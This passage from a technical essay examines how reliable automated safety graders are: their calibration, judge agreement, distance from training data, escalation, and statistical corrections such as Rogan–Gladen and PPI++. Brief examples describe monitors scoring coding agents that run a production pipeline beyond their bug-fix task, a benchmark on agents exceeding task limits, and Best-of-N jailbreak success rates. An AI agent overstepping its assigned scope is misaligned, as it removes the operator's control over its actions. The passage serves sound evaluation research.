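| Llama Guard 3 | 17.1 (Qwen) | 36.5 (Koala) | 27.8 |
| WildGuard | 9.2 (Qwen) | 37.3 (Koala) | 19.8 |
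| HarmBench | 6.4 (Qwen) | 26.7 (Koala) | 20.1 |

The validation set has only about 600 outputs, or at most 60 per model on average. Measured calibration error tends to be too high in small samples, so some of the variation is noise. Liu and colleagues attribute the rest to training data. Llama Guard was trained on responses from Meta's own models, while WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier were trained on a wider mix. The averages fit that explanation, although HarmBench's developers had used this same validation set to develop their classifier.

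A well-calibrated grader can still grade poorly. Llama Guard was best calibrated on Llama 2's responses, but its F1 score there was 44.4, its lowest for any of the ten models. This may be because Llama 2 refused most requests, which would give the classifier many easy harmless outputs and few harmful ones to find.

A grader's confidence can also come from the request rather than the response it is grading. When a blank space replaced every response, so that only the requests differed, Llama Guard 3 gave an average 62.9% probability of "safe" after harmless requests and 16.4% after harmful ones.

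The usual fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a constant T chosen on labelled data. If the two scores differ by 4, the confidence is 98%, and T = 2 lowers it to 88%. Liu and colleagues chose T on one set of user prompts and applied it everywhere. For responses, this reduced the average calibration error for eight of nine classifiers, by between 0.5 and 3.3 points, and raised it by 3.1 points for the ninth. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) chose T for six general models on half of a pool of benchmark items and tested it on the other half, where it cut the error to between a sixth and a third of its original size. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that temperature scaling works much better with labels from the population being graded.

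Temperature scaling also doesn't change how outputs rank by confidence, so it can't help people choose which ones to read. For that, wrong verdicts need to have lower confidence than right ones. Hu tested this by removing the half of the items on which each model was least confident, as if people had reviewed them. The error rate on the remaining half was 8.4% for Gemma 2 9B, down from 17.3% overall. For OLMo 2 7B it was still 24.7%, down from about 32%, even though OLMo was better calibrated than Gemma. Token probabilities were best for ranking errors, ahead of the confidence models stated in words. Agreement among repeated answers from the same model was a weaker signal.

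Newer classifiers still make confident mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average calibration error of 13.8 points for Qwen3Guard on held-out benchmarks. The paper's own classifier, which compares how well the text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe", had an average error of 8.8 points and gave fewer wrong verdicts with over 90% confidence. Confident wrong verdicts matter most here because a reviewer who reads only the outputs the classifier was unsure about never sees them.

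Graders that reason before answering can fail to produce a usable confidence score. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such grader's probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1. The verdict probably just repeats the conclusion the model has already written out, so the verdict's probability is little indication of whether the reasoning was sound.

### Judges that differ in severity

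Some prompted judges return a severity score, and evaluators often send every output that scores above a cutoff to a reviewer. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 language models scored 2,904 records of coding agents from 1 to 10, using the same rubrics. Two of the cases show how much their scores differed.

| Case | Reference | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
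|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs a production pipeline when asked only to fix a bug and write tests | 8 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Agent commits a website token that is public by design | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

With a cutoff of 7, GPT-5.5 would send both cases to a reviewer, while the two Claude models would send neither. Yet Opus 4.8 was the best single judge at ranking records by severity, and it put these two in the right order. An evaluator who changes judges therefore has to choose a new cutoff or review a fixed number of the highest-scoring records.

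A group of language models that had been told which failure was inserted produced the reference scores. Apollo Research adjusted that process until it matched the researchers' view in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed. The comparison still partly favors judges that score like the reference models, but the differences between judges don't depend on the reference.

### Agreement among several graders

If several graders disagree about an output, at least one of them is wrong under any single definition of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* summarises the votes in a Judge Concordance score. If p is the share of graders that mark an output as harmful, the score is one minus the binary entropy of p:

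concordance = 1 − [−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)]

When all four graders vote "harmful", the score is 1. When three of the four do, the entropy is 0.81 and the score is about 0.19. An even split gives a score of 0. With a fixed panel, the score contains no more information than the number of dissenting votes, but it is convenient for averaging over many outputs.

Treating agreement as a sign of accuracy assumes that graders make different mistakes. If four graders were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, all four would be right on 41% of outputs and wrong on 0.16%. A unanimous verdict would then be right more than 99% of the time.

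In the human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the graders were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong on several of the 100 harmful requests, so checking for disagreement among them would probably have missed those errors. The graders' average scores also had no clear relation to human ratings. Shared errors were probably more common in the audit's pre-flagged sample than in an ordinary test run, but evaluators would most want a second opinion on outputs like the ones in that sample.

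Statisticians can express the overlap as a number of effective votes. For n graders whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one of the 1,000 items. Instead, all nine were wrong on 51 items and right on 290, so a unanimous verdict could be wrong up to 15% of the time.

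Adding more judges of the same sort barely helps, because the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the average correlation between judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product labels for online shops, combined 21 judge configurations with an average correlation of 0.36. Together they were worth 2.6 effective votes, and an unlimited number would have been worth 2.8. Errors correlated more strongly between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for a model already in use.

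Apollo Research found the same pattern within the Claude and GPT families, where correlations between errors reached 0.78 and 0.76. Unlike in the safety audit, averaging judges from different families improved the scores. Apollo's judges were individually good and were biased in different directions, so averaging cancelled some of their biases, though it can't cancel a mistake that every judge makes.

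### Distance from the training examples

A different approach ignores the verdict and measures how unusual an output is. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does this for the inputs to a safety classifier. It represents each input as a list of numbers, f, taken from the classifier's second-to-last layer. It then calculates the average list μ for safe training examples and for unsafe ones, and a matrix Σ describing how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to each average is

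distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Dividing by the variation means that a difference counts for less where training examples already differ a lot. For example, a gap of 4 units counts as 4 if the standard deviation is 1, but as 1 if it is 4. AdaptiveGuard takes the smaller of the two distances and flags the input if that distance exceeds a threshold.

This requires the training examples, which developers often don't release. LeVine and colleagues therefore suggest an energy score for reward models, which needs only the scores R for two responses a and b to a prompt p:

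energy = −log(e^R(p, a) + e^R(p, b))

Higher energy is supposed to indicate less familiar material. Reward model scores of 3 and 1 give an energy of −3.1, while scores of −1 and −3 give 0.9. The model is equally confident in both cases because confidence depends only on the difference between the scores, so energy can distinguish cases that confidence can't. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) introduced the energy score for ordinary classifiers and found that it detected unfamiliar inputs better than confidence did.

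Using energy is harder to justify with reward models. Their usual training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so energy differences between prompts may reflect arbitrary offsets in the scores as well as unfamiliarity.

Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would flag some outputs that are easy to grade and miss some that the grader gets wrong. For example, a plain refusal written as a sea shanty is unlike most training examples but easy to grade. An English chat answer about medication may resemble thousands of training examples and still be hard to grade, because its safety depends on one dose. A grader that never learned a drug slang term may represent a message containing it as small talk, close to its harmless training examples, and pass it with high confidence.

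Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that methods based on a classifier's uncertainty flag outputs that are hard to classify, and methods based on its internal features flag outputs whose features are far from those of the training data, though neither property means that an output is unfamiliar. Larger models and more data don't remove the problem, because a classifier learns features for telling its classes apart, not for recognising new material. A separate model can estimate the probability density of outputs and flag the improbable ones, but Li and colleagues find fundamental limitations in that approach too.

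Outputs can move closer to a grader's training data while disagreement among graders rises. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) varied how strongly training kept language models close to their starting point. With stronger restraint, the models' responses moved closer to the average of the reward model's training data, as measured by the angle between their internal representations, but a group of reward models disagreed more about them. An evaluator who relied on distance alone would have checked the responses with the least disagreement. The experiment didn't measure grading error, so it can't show which signal was the better warning.

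### Abstaining and escalating

Evaluators can use a confidence signal to decide when a grader should abstain. The grader judges outputs whose confidence is above a cutoff, and the rest go to people or a stronger grader. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose the cutoff so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

The method starts with a sample of human-labelled outputs and a very strict cutoff. It counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels and uses the binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. It then loosens the cutoff step by step and stops before the upper limit exceeds the target. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, with 90% certainty. If a cutoff accepts 200 labelled outputs and 12 verdicts are wrong, the upper limit is about 9%, so the cutoff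 passes. If a looser cutoff accepts 250 and 20 are wrong, it fails because the upper limit is nearly 11%, even though the observed rate is 8%.

Jung and colleagues tested this more cautious method on comparisons of chatbot answers, with a target of 85% agreement, using 1,000 random divisions into labelled and test data. Choosing GPT-4's cutoff from the observed rate alone met the target in 54% of the divisions. Their method met it in 91%, using a cascade that started with a small model and passed uncertain cases first to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. The cascade graded 63% of the comparisons. People agreed with one another less often on the cases it left ungraded than on those it graded (82% against 90%), so reviewers may need more than one label for each ungraded case.

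The guarantee assumes that the labelled sample and the outputs being graded are independent draws from the same population. If the new outputs come from a different population, verdicts with the same confidence can have a different error rate. Suppose accepted verdicts are wrong 6% of the time in the labelled sample. In the new evaluation, 30% of the accepted outputs are agent logs, on which confident verdicts are wrong 40% of the time, and the error rate on the rest is still 6%. The overall error rate among accepted verdicts is then about 16%. The rule does not detect this increase because it uses only the grader's confidence, which has not changed.

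*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that the style or length of a new model's outputs can change what a given judge score means, even when the prompts are identical. It recommends using labelled outputs from the new model to check whether the scores still predict human labels on average. If they don't, the evaluator has to recalibrate or make no claim about the level of quality.

Jung and colleagues tested their method on new chatbots by dividing the data so that no model appeared in both the labelled and test parts. The method still met its 85% target in 91% of the divisions, although the share of comparisons it graded fell from 63% to 55%. This is encouraging for grading new chatbots on familiar kinds of conversation. But the divisions were random, so the new models resembled the old ones on average, and all the answers came from the same kind of conversation. The test doesn't cover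 a later generation of models, a new format or a new subject.

Newer methods have the same dependence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tries a second kind of automated evaluation on uncertain cases before abstaining, which lets it grade more of them with a similar guarantee. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work in which such guarantees failed after the data changed, unless someone verified them again.

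Safety evaluators should also set a limit on how many harmful outputs the grader misses, separate from the target for overall agreement. When harm is rare, a grader that confidently marks every output harmless could meet a 95% agreement target without ever abstaining.

### Correcting confidence group by group

A grader can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on particular kinds of output. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in its choice between two answers, and people agree with it 65% of the time when it chooses the longer answer and 95% of the time when it chooses the shorter one. If both cases are equally common, the average agreement is 80%, which matches the judge's confidence. But the judge is overconfident about longer answers and underconfident about shorter ones, so rescaling its confidence with a single temperature can't correct both errors.

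*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes CallM, a method for correcting a judge's confidence. It uses human-labelled comparisons to learn where the confidence is systematically too high or too low, then adjusts it for similar cases. The evaluator doesn't have to name the groups of similar cases, because CallM looks for patterns in a numerical representation of the difference between the two answers.

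On five datasets, CallM typically reduced the worst group's calibration error by 64% for groups defined by the answers' order, 60% for length and 46% for model family. It also raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, since some corrections moved the judge's confidence across 50% and changed its choice. Telling CallM which groups to check reduced the remaining length error by about a third on average.

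These tests all drew the labelled and test comparisons from the same dataset, so they don't show that a correction carries over to new material. CallM's developers warn that it may not protect groups missing from the labelled data, and that its guarantees are weaker for rare groups. So far, it handles only choices between two answers. An evaluator facing a new format can use it to get more out of human labels, but only after people have provided them.

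### Using the signals to direct human labelling

Outputs on which graders from different model families disagree are probably the best place to start, because at least one grader must be wrong about each. Low-confidence grades are easier to collect and include many borderline cases, provided the grader is known to be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Distance from the grader's training data is more useful for finding kinds of output that nobody has labelled yet. If the most distant outputs are agent logs, for example, the evaluator can treat them as a separate group and label a random sample, including logs on which the graders agree.

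People also have to label a random sample of the outputs that no signal flagged. Suppose the signals flag 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and the grader is wrong on 20% of those and 2% of the rest. The signals work well, but labeling every flagged output would find 200 errors and miss 180.

Evaluators need labels however good the signals become, because confidence, agreement and distance depend only on the outputs and the graders. If an evaluator adopted a different safety policy but kept the same graders and instructions, every signal would stay the same, but the correct labels and the graders' error rates would change.

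## Correcting a reported rate for the grader's errors

An evaluator can use human labels on a random audit sample to correct the share of outputs that the grader flagged. Three corrections are common: solving for the true rate using the grader's false positive and false negative rates, subtracting the grader's average error, and multiplying the flagged share by the grader's precision. The first two work when the audit sample comes from the outputs being graded. The third is wrong even then, because it ignores the harmful outputs that the grader missed. If the sample comes from an older model or another format, the corrected figure can be further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

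### Inverting the error rates

Let θ be the true share of harmful outputs, q1 the grader's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The earlier formula for the reported rate, here called the flagged share p, adds the harmful outputs that the grader caught to its false alarms:

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ × (q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0), and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

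The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to prompted judges. The numerator subtracts the share of outputs that the grader would flag if every output were harmless. Dividing by the denominator, Youden's J, undoes the shrinkage that the grader's errors cause. If a grader with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 14% of outputs, the corrected rate is (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 10%.

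The flagged share can be too high or too low. It equals the true rate when false alarms and misses are equally numerous, which happens at

θ = (1 − q0) / ((1 − q0) + (1 − q1))

The grader overstates harm when the true rate is below the balance point and understates it when the true rate is above. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. It measured a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, which put the balance point at 19.9%. Correction changed raw rates near 20% by less than a percentage point, but changed rates of 5% to 8% by more. By the formula, a raw 5% becomes 2.1%. If the specificity had been 95%, the same 5% would have become zero. Safety evaluations often report rates this low, so their corrected figures depend heavily on a specificity that the evaluator knows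 only approximately.

Lee and colleagues also give the variance of the corrected rate, where n is the number of graded outputs and m0 and m1 are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs in the audit sample:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

When harm is rare, θ² is tiny and (1 − θ)² is close to 1, so the uncertainty about specificity matters most. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining labels between the two classes. For the grader above, the best division is about six harmless outputs for every harmful one. An evaluator who wants to know how much harm the grader misses needs to favour harmful outputs instead.

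An evaluator who already has the labels could also ignore the grader and report the share of harmful outputs in a random audit sample. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better, assuming an unlimited supply of graded outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction cannot help at any true rate unless both exceed about 85%. With both at 95%, it helps only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. At a true rate of 1%, both need to be about 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, was good enough for the correction to help. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another collection of chatbot answers.

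### Subtracting the grader's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. Counting "harmful" as 1 and "harmless" as 0, the estimate is

PPI estimate = grader's average on all the other outputs − average of (grader's verdict − person's label) in the audit sample

Suppose people label 1,000 outputs and find 102 harmful, while the grader flags 144 of the same outputs. The grader therefore overestimates the rate by 4.2 percentage points on this sample. If it flags 14.0% of another 10,000 outputs, PPI subtracts the 4.2 points to get an estimate of 9.8%.

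A refinement called PPI++ starts instead from the average of the human labels, which is 10.2% in this example. The grader flagged 14.4% of the audit sample and 14.0% of the rest, which suggests that the audit sample contained slightly more harm than usual. PPI++ therefore adjusts the estimate by a fraction λ of that difference, choosing λ to make the uncertainty as small as possible. With λ at 0.6, the estimate falls by 0.24 points to just under 10%. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses the human average unchanged. As the grader gets closer to guessing, the best λ approaches 0, so a bad grader has little effect on the estimate.

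Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, Rogan–Gladen has a larger variance than PPI unless the grader is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, a well-tuned PPI++ does as well as any method of this kind can. Their formulas give the following margins of error for the example, with a true rate of 10%, a specificity of 95%, and two values of sensitivity.

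| Method | 95% margin if sensitivity is 95% | 95% margin if sensitivity is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels, no grader | ±1.9 points | ±1.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.7 points | ±3.1 points |
| PPI | ±1.5 points | ±1.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.2 points | ±1.6 points |

With the worse grader, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less informative estimate than the 1,000 human labels would give alone, because it uses the labels only to measure the grader's errors and ignores their evidence about how common harm is.

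The differences were larger in Chen and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judged 414 to 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of chatbots, and the researchers used a tenth of the human votes as the audit sample. J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, out of a possible 100. But the 41 to 49 human votes in the audit sample would alone give an interval of roughly 24 to 26 points by the usual formula, so the judges seem to have added nothing useful here, even with the best correction.

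Turning a grader's scores into verdicts before correcting them loses information. *Causal Judge Evaluation* compared the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses verdicts, with a method that learns how a grader's continuous score relates to the correct label. On 9,999 Arena comparisons, the margin of error was about 13.6 points with Rogan–Gladen, even at the best cutoff for turning scores into verdicts, and 1.5 points with the method that uses scores.

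### Multiplying by precision

Labelling only the flagged outputs gives the grader's precision, and multiplying the flagged share by precision removes the false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* adjusted its attack success rates this way. Precision equals θ × q1 / p, as Chen and colleagues note, so the product is

p × precision = θ × q1

If people read only the flagged outputs and remove the false positives, the corrected rate includes only the harm that the grader caught. If sensitivity is 60% and 10% of outputs are harmful, the corrected rate is 6%, even if people read every flagged output. It can serve as a lower bound on the true rate. To estimate the true rate, the evaluator also has to label some unflagged outputs, use them to estimate how much harm the grader missed, and add that to the corrected rate.

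Because precision also rises and falls with the true rate of harm, it is a poor figure to carry from one model to another.

### Using an audit sample from other outputs

If the audit sample comes from an older model, each correction assumes that some property of the grader has not changed. Rogan–Gladen assumes the same sensitivity and specificity. PPI assumes the same average error, which is the share of all outputs that are false alarms minus the share that are misses. Multiplying the reported rate by precision assumes the same precision and also that the grader misses nothing.

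In the table below, the evaluator audits an old model with a true rate of 20% and finds that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. The evaluator then applies those results to a new model. In the first case, only the true rate changes. In the second, the true rate stays at 20%, but the grader catches only 60% of the new model's harmful outputs.

| | True rate falls to 5% | Sensitivity falls to 60% |
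|---|---|---|
| True rate on the new model | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Flagged share, uncorrected | 9.5% | 16.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.0% | 12.2% |
| PPI | 6.5% | 13.0% |
| Flagged share × precision | 7.8% | 13.2% |

The first case is pure label shift, which only Rogan–Gladen handles correctly. Lee and colleagues show this in general and confirm it by simulation. When they held the true rate in the test set at 50% and varied it in the audit sample from 25% to 75%, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* repeated the test with real comparisons and found an average bias below 0.7 points for Rogan–Gladen, compared with up to 14 points for its own method.

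In the second case, a coverage gap, every correction fails and the uncorrected figure is closest to the truth. PPI could still give the right rate if the extra misses happened to match the extra false alarms, but nothing ensures that they do. Lee and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both sets of outputs. But error rates also depend on the outputs being graded. They acknowledge in an appendix that length, style or the type of prompt could break the assumption, and suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group, and combining the results. This helps when the new outputs are a different mixture of familiar groups, but not when they include a group that nobody has labelled.

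PPI++ doesn't avoid the assumption. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that if an evaluator borrows the audit sample from another model, PPI++ is unbiased only when λ equals 1/J, which makes it identical to the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the first case above, the grader flagged 23% of the old model's outputs, so PPI++ with this λ would start from the old model's 20% and add (9.5 − 23) / 0.9 = −15 points, which again gives 5%.

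### A corrected rate of 0% when the true rate is 15%

Suppose a grader flags 10% of a new model's outputs. In an earlier validation its sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, so the evaluator calculates

(0.10 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0 / 0.80 = 0%

If a grader with a specificity of 90% flags 10% of outputs, the corrected estimate of the harmful rate is zero, because the grader would flag that many even if every output were harmless. With 500 labelled outputs of each class from the earlier validation and 10,000 new outputs, the 95% interval for the harmful rate would run from 0% to about 3%.

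Now suppose that on this model the sensitivity is really 50% and the specificity 97%. The right calculation is

(0.10 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.47 ≈ 15%

In 1,000 outputs, about 149 are harmful. The grader catches half of them and wrongly flags about 26 harmless ones, which together make up the reported 10%. This uncorrected rate is too low by a third, but the "corrected" rate is at or near zero, with a narrow interval.

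Fiedler derives how large such an error is. If Δq1 and Δq0 are the true sensitivity and specificity minus the borrowed ones, then with large samples

bias = [θ × Δq1 − (1 − θ) × Δq0] / borrowed J

Here the first term is 0.149 × (−0.40) and the second is 0.851 × 0.07. Each has a magnitude of about 0.06, and dividing their combined magnitude by 0.80 gives the full error of 15 points. The 7-point rise in specificity therefore contributed as much to the error as the 40-point fall in sensitivity, even though higher specificity sounds like an improvement. Because the correction divides by J, the same mistake about the error rates causes a larger error with a weaker grader.

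The correction formula can give an impossible rate, which is a useful warning. The result is below 0% when the grader flags fewer outputs than false alarms alone should produce, and above 100% when it flags a larger share of outputs than its supposed sensitivity. Standard practice is to cut such values off at 0% or 100%, which hides the warning, so evaluators should look at the original figure first.

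Adjusting the pass mark instead of the estimate has the same problem. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same equation to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged share. If the limit on harm is 5% and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a model passes when the grader flags less than 14% of its outputs. The model in the example passes easily, even though its rate of harm is three times the permitted rate. With the grader's real error rates, the limit on the flagged share would have been 5.4%, and the model would have failed.

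Correction formulas are of little use when a grader flags almost nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automated check on a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, in which human review found 23 distinct defects. With no flags, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a rate of zero or less for any grader better than chance. This check was an extreme case because it reacted only to technical failures and ignored the quality scores that a judge had recorded. But low sensitivity is nearly as much of a problem, because the corrected rate then depends heavily on specificity. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if such a check had a sensitivity of 20% and flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate would be 50% with perfect specificity and 33% with a specificity of 95%. These numbers are only illustrative, since they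 had not measured specificity.

### Comparing two models with one audit sample

Evaluators who already have labels for an older model may be tempted to apply its error rates to a new one as well. When both models share q0 and q1, the false alarm terms cancel in the difference between their corrected rates:

corrected difference = (p for model A − p for model B) / J

The shared correction divides the raw difference between the two models' rates by J, so it can't change which model comes out ahead. If the grader ranks the models in the wrong order, the correction keeps that order and exaggerates the gap.

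Fiedler demonstrates this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and a judge read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right choice. The answer key replaced human labels, so the rates are shares of correct answers. A third of the questions served as the audit sample. The shared correction used only the labels for Qwen, while PPI++ divided the same number of labels between the two models. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

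| Subject | J for Gemma | J for Qwen | True difference | Raw | Rogan–Gladen, shared | PPI++, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.397 | 0.516 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | 0.094 | 0.382 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Law | 0.142 | 0.184 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | 0.342 | 0.446 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen by 4.8 points, but the shared correction made it appear 33 points worse. The 95% interval was −49.3 to −19.4, so the result looked conclusive. The judge recognised 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's, and it accepted more than half of the wrong reasoning from both models. Its J for Gemma was 0.094, which means it barely distinguished Gemma's correct reasoning from its wrong reasoning. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 points by Qwen's J of 0.382 gives almost exactly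 the corrected difference of −33.

Measuring Gemma's own error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting estimate was too imprecise to be much use. With separate labels for each model, the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

PPI++ did better. In mathematics, law and engineering, its intervals contained the true difference with both of the judges that Fiedler tried. In biology, its estimate had the right sign but was too high, and the interval, from +5.9 to +23.7, just excluded the true difference. Doubling the labels narrowed the interval to between +9.0 and +19.5 but barely changed the estimate. An unlucky division of the questions would explain this. With a weak judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the audit labels, and all the estimates for a subject used the same random third of its questions. If Gemma did unusually well on that third by chance, adding labels from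 it would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. It would be better to use several random divisions in any repeat of this comparison.

In mathematics, the shared correction put Gemma clearly behind although the two models were practically tied, and the diagnostics did not reveal the problem. J was moderate for both models, and the interval for the difference between their J values, −0.253 to +0.016, included zero, so a reader could have concluded that sharing the error rates was safe. In law, the raw difference was almost perfect by luck. The judge put the two models' accuracies at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%, and the errors cancelled.

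Fiedler's simulations test the two causes of failure separately. In one set, the true difference between the models was fixed at 5 points and the difference in J at 0.05, while the judge became steadily worse. The shared correction's intervals missed the true difference too often even with a moderately good judge, and more often as J fell. In the other set, one model's J stayed at 0.3 while the other's rose. By the time the gap in J reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw figures. PPI++ with separate labels stayed close to the intended 95% coverage throughout. The simulations drew the audit and test data from the same population, as PPI++ assumes, so they show only how it performs when that assumption holds.

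### Testing whether an old correction still works

Labelling a full audit sample for every model is expensive, and sometimes an old correction still works for a new model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes checking whether it does with about 50 to 200 new labels for each evaluated model. The evaluator uses the old correction to predict the labels, then tests whether the average difference between the labels and the predictions is zero.

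The researchers tried this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, which five versions of a chatbot answered. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and grades from the much more expensive GPT-5 stood in for human grades. They fitted the correction to the first version and tested it on the other four. It worked for the same model with a different random seed, a larger model, and one with a different system prompt. It failed for a version told to be unhelpful, overrating its answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this error did not change the ranking, where that version still came last. In a separate test on programming tasks, where GPT-4o mini graded its own answers, the correction also failed, with an error of 0.065.

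The check would easily catch the 0% example, because people would find about 15 harmful outputs in a random 100 from that model where the correction predicted none. It is much less likely to catch small errors. If a grader is wrong on 8.5% of outputs, 200 labels are enough to estimate its average error only to within about 4 percentage points either way, so a correction that turned a true rate of 5% into 2% would usually pass. For rare harms, a pass is therefore not very informative unless the evaluator also reports how large an error the check could have missed.

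The check also tests only the average error, so a correction can pass if it overstates harm in English chats and understates it in agent logs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* suggests repeating the check in ten bands of predicted score. An evaluator who suspects a problem with a particular format or language can also repeat it for that group, though this requires more labels.

### Choosing and reporting a correction

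The preferred method is to have people label a fresh random sample of outputs from each evaluated model, then apply PPI++ to each model using its own labels. The report should give the share of outputs the grader flagged, the estimate from human labels alone and the corrected estimate, each with an interval. If the interval from human labels alone is as narrow as the corrected one, the grader adds little precision, and the estimate from human labels is simpler and easier to defend.

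If the only labels are for an older model's outputs, Rogan–Gladen is the right formula in principle, because it alone allows for a change in the true rate. The evaluator needs a reason to believe that the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, and has no such reason when the outputs have a new format or involve a new kind of harm. The evaluator should also run the check above with at least a few dozen new labels.

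Without new labels, the evaluator can still show how much the answer depends on the assumptions. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, does this with a judge known to flag too much. Its main results are a lower bound, which counts only the violations a program can verify, and an uncorrected estimate, which adds the judge's flags. It reports the corrected rate separately as a sensitivity analysis. In the example with 10% flagged, the evaluator would have to report a range that includes both 0% and 15%.

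Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for every model, and the difference in J between models, all with confidence intervals. Neither J nor the difference has a safe cutoff, and the intervals are wide when harm is rare. Suppose people label 500 outputs from each of two models and find 50 harmful ones in each sample, and the grader has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% on both. The 95% confidence interval is then about ±0.14 for each J and ±0.19 for the difference. An interval for the difference that includes zero can therefore also include a gap large enough to distort a comparison, so it doesn't justify sharing labels between the models.

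When J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim, because trying other estimators until one gives a pleasing answer adds another bias. An evaluator who had planned to write that the new model produces half as much harmful output might write that it produces less, if PPI++ with separate labels supports that. If the two models' intervals overlap heavily, the evaluator can report only that the grader flagged fewer of the new model's outputs. If the interval for J includes zero, the grader may be doing no better than chance on that model, so any claim about its rate of harm has to come from the human labels.

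## Deciding what an automated safety evaluation supports

Safety reports often use a grader's figures to support claims such as "harmful outputs are rarer than one in a thousand", "this attack works" or "the new model is safer than the old one". Harmful outputs that the grader misses undermine the claim that harm is rare, and harmless outputs that it flags undermine the claim that an attack works. A comparison between two models is unreliable if the grader makes different errors on each. The evaluator therefore needs to know which claim the report will make before deciding which errors to measure.

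In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which of two graders is better depends on the claim being made. The paper describes a human audit of 500 outputs from a small Qwen model under a Best-of-N attack. Only 14% of the outputs flagged by one grader, Granite, were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench's classifier. But of the harmful outputs that at least one of the two graders flagged, Granite flagged 85% and HarmBench's classifier flagged 30%.

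An evaluator who wants to show that the attack works would do well to count only outputs that both graders flagged, because 88% of those were harmful. Granite would be the better choice for showing that harm is rare, but it isn't good enough alone. Of 96 outputs that both graders had passed, people judged 3 harmful, or about 3,000 in every 100,000.

### What no flags in 1,000 outputs shows

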